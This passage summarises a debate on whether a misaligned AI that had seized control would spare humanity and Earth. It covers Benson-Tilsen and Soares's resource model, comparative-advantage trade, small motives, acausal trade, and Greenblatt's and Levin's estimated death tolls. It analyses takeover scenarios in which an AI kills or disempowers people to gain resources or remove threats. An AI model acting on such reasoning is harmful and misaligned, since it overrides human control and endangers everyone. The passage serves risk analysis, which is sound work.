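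Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same result in their formal model. An indifferent agent might take even resources it has no use for, because a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses leaves the agent no worse off. An agent that cares about Earth can leave it alone only if Δ, the most that Earth's condition can matter to it, is at least as large as *U* − *u*, the gain from using Earth. The figures above give a rough size for that gain. If an AI's score rose in proportion to the sunlight it collected, Earth's light would add 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. Δ would then be large enough if Earth's condition mattered to the AI by one billionth of the total.

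A large Δ is necessary for sparing Earth but does not guarantee it, because Δ measures how much the AI cares about Earth's condition, not which condition it prefers. An AI that strongly wanted to turn Earth into a data centre would also have a large Δ.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers the indifferent case true but uninteresting, since nobody needs a theorem to predict that a person who does not care about coffee beans will grind them up. The model also takes the agent's concern for each region as given, so it provides no reason to expect low concern for the human region. If designers made that concern high, the same theorem would imply that the agent brings resources to Earth from elsewhere. Designers could also make the agent give a lower score to any action that people would probably judge catastrophic.

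This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves name choosing the right goals as one of two ways to avoid the outcome it describes. The other is to build agents that don't maximize anything. But designers can't directly set how much an AI cares about Earth. They train it on examples and rewards, and have only limited ways to check what it has come to value.

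### Could people pay for themselves?

Even if an AI did not care about people, they might offer it something in exchange for sunlight. The usual argument for such a trade rests on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's discovery that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Yudkowsky gives an example with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia bakes all 60 buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

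The trade saves Freedonia one hour. If it could save ten hours by seizing and using Sylvania's land, after subtracting the hours spent on the invasion, it would do better to invade. Ricardo's argument assumes that both sides keep what they have, and it doesn't show that people's work is worth more to an AI than the land and light they live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but in many places their work no longer earned enough to buy their hay.

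Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leads to the same answer. Their agent trades as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force. That could protect people from an AI that was only moderately strong, but not from one that could easily take what it wanted.

People might even have negative value to an AI. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several AI guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive. These replies are convincing if the AI has finished taking over, but much less so if it could still lose.

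### Small motives

Sparing Earth would take so little from an AI that a very small motive might be enough. Christiano treats this as the central point of the dispute. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting strangers, wild places they will never visit, and gods that most other people don't believe in. Christiano knows of no convincing account of AI psychology in which an AI would reliably care less than that about the civilization that made it.

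*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that training on human writing, or alignment work that only partly succeeds, might give an AI the kind of regard for humanity that people would have for an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to wipe out such a civilization, even if they had no wish to create one.

Greenblatt adds a second source of motives, the possibility of rewards from others. The AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for letting humanity survive. It might also take part in *acausal trade*, in which agents that can never communicate each predict what the other would do in return for a favour, and act on the prediction. For example, humans who kept control of their own AI in some other part of reality might treat AIs well on the understanding that AIs elsewhere spare their makers.

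In the comments, Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive at about 35%. The figure for trade is about 75%, but only if the AI takes acausal trade seriously and nobody outbids the people who want us alive. If the two were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of at least one would be

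1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%.

Without trade the figure would be 35%, so someone who finds acausal trade implausible should be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt. The two sources are also linked, as Greenblatt accepts. If kindness to weak strangers is rare among powerful minds, it will be rare both in our AI and among its possible trading partners.

Soares has looked closely at these trades and has not found them convincing, though he does not rule out an alien zoo or a small future on a spare asteroid. He thinks that making an AI care about us even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem. He also expects that an AI that cared a little about something like humans would build an improved version of them instead of keeping the originals. Other buyers might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, or one they had altered to their taste.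 So a motive strong enough to justify the resources our survival requires could still lead to one of these other outcomes.

### Whether a slight preference buys anything

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that a billionth of the universe is still an enormous amount. Someone who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI with a slight preference for Earth's survival might still choose the extra galaxies every time.

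An AI has *linear returns* if each additional galaxy is worth as much to it as the last. Such an AI loses about 0.3 of a galaxy, or 30 billion stars, if it delays by a month. It will accept that delay to spare people only if it values their survival more than those stars, which amount to about four for every person alive.

An AI willing to give people a fixed share of whatever it has, say one part in ten billion, would readily accept the loss from the month, which is only one part in 66 billion.

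The size of space has opposite effects on these two AIs. If ten times as many galaxies were within reach, an AI that delayed by a month would lose ten times as many stars. The first AI would have to value people ten times as highly to spare them, while the second would have more resources. More reachable space therefore makes Earth less safe from an AI with linear returns, even though the vastness of space is supposed to protect Earth. Thorstad calls the general problem "rapid swamping", in which an AI values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

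Greenblatt replies that the commenter is describing a slight preference, whereas caring slightly means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however large they grow. People often show motives of this kind. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or exterminate aliens when leaving them alone would take so few resources. These utilitarians would be respecting those who already exist, and wouldn't reconsider as the reward grew.

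The critics answer that people behave like this because they are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers, and that a more capable mind would not share this weakness. But an AI could follow a rule against killing without being confused about the numbers. Thorstad notes that philosophers have long used such rules, along with limits on how much value any outcome can have, to block this sort of trade-off.

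Greenblatt's reply meets the objection, but it also means the estimate can count fewer AIs as likely to spare Earth. The AI's concern for people must keep pace with its wealth, or it must follow a rule that no reward can override. Merely preferring a world with people to the same world without them, as a great many AIs might, is not enough. The AI must also keep sparing Earth through years of decisions, even though it could save time at each one by giving up. And if small motives to spare Earth count, so do small motives to do something else with it, such as making it more beautiful or more productive by a standard that leaves people out.

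### Greenblatt's estimates

From these considerations, Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85% chance that misaligned AIs that have already taken over would have some small motive to save people, and a 20% chance that this motive would fail anyway because of impatience, a race or neglect. That leaves a nearly 70% chance that people survive industrial expansion for this reason. Greenblatt then raises the figure slightly, because some AIs might care a good deal and others might not want to expand quickly.

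| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Altogether, Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of people who die is

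25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 50%.

In later comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. He raised his estimate of the chance of something that amounts to extinction to about 25%, partly because of doubts about what should count as extinction.

In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin argues that outcomes in the middle are unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and an AI would then either lose or decide to remove the threat completely. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the people on board.

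Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a few survivors in something like a zoo. If the last two cases are the ones in which AI takes over, and the middle one kills half of humanity on average, expected deaths after a takeover are

(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%,

which is the figure Levin gives. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate the price of our survival in galaxies at all. When today's models defy people, they often seem confused or caught up in a malicious role, and an AI in that state might kill people even at a high cost to itself.

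Part of the disagreement is whether an AI would need to kill people to win. Greenblatt points out that most coups kill few people, and that an AI might do better to build up power quietly. Critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign customers to sell to, whereas an AI might need neither. None of these numbers comes from data, and Greenblatt and Levin both say moderate changes in them should not affect what anyone does about AI.

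Neither gives a probability that ecosystems would survive. It is probably lower than the figure for people, because preserving a living planet takes more resources than building shelters and because most of the motives Greenblatt describes are about humans. The exception would be an AI that cared about nature but not about people, which might preserve the forests and oceans and see eight billion people as the main threat to them.
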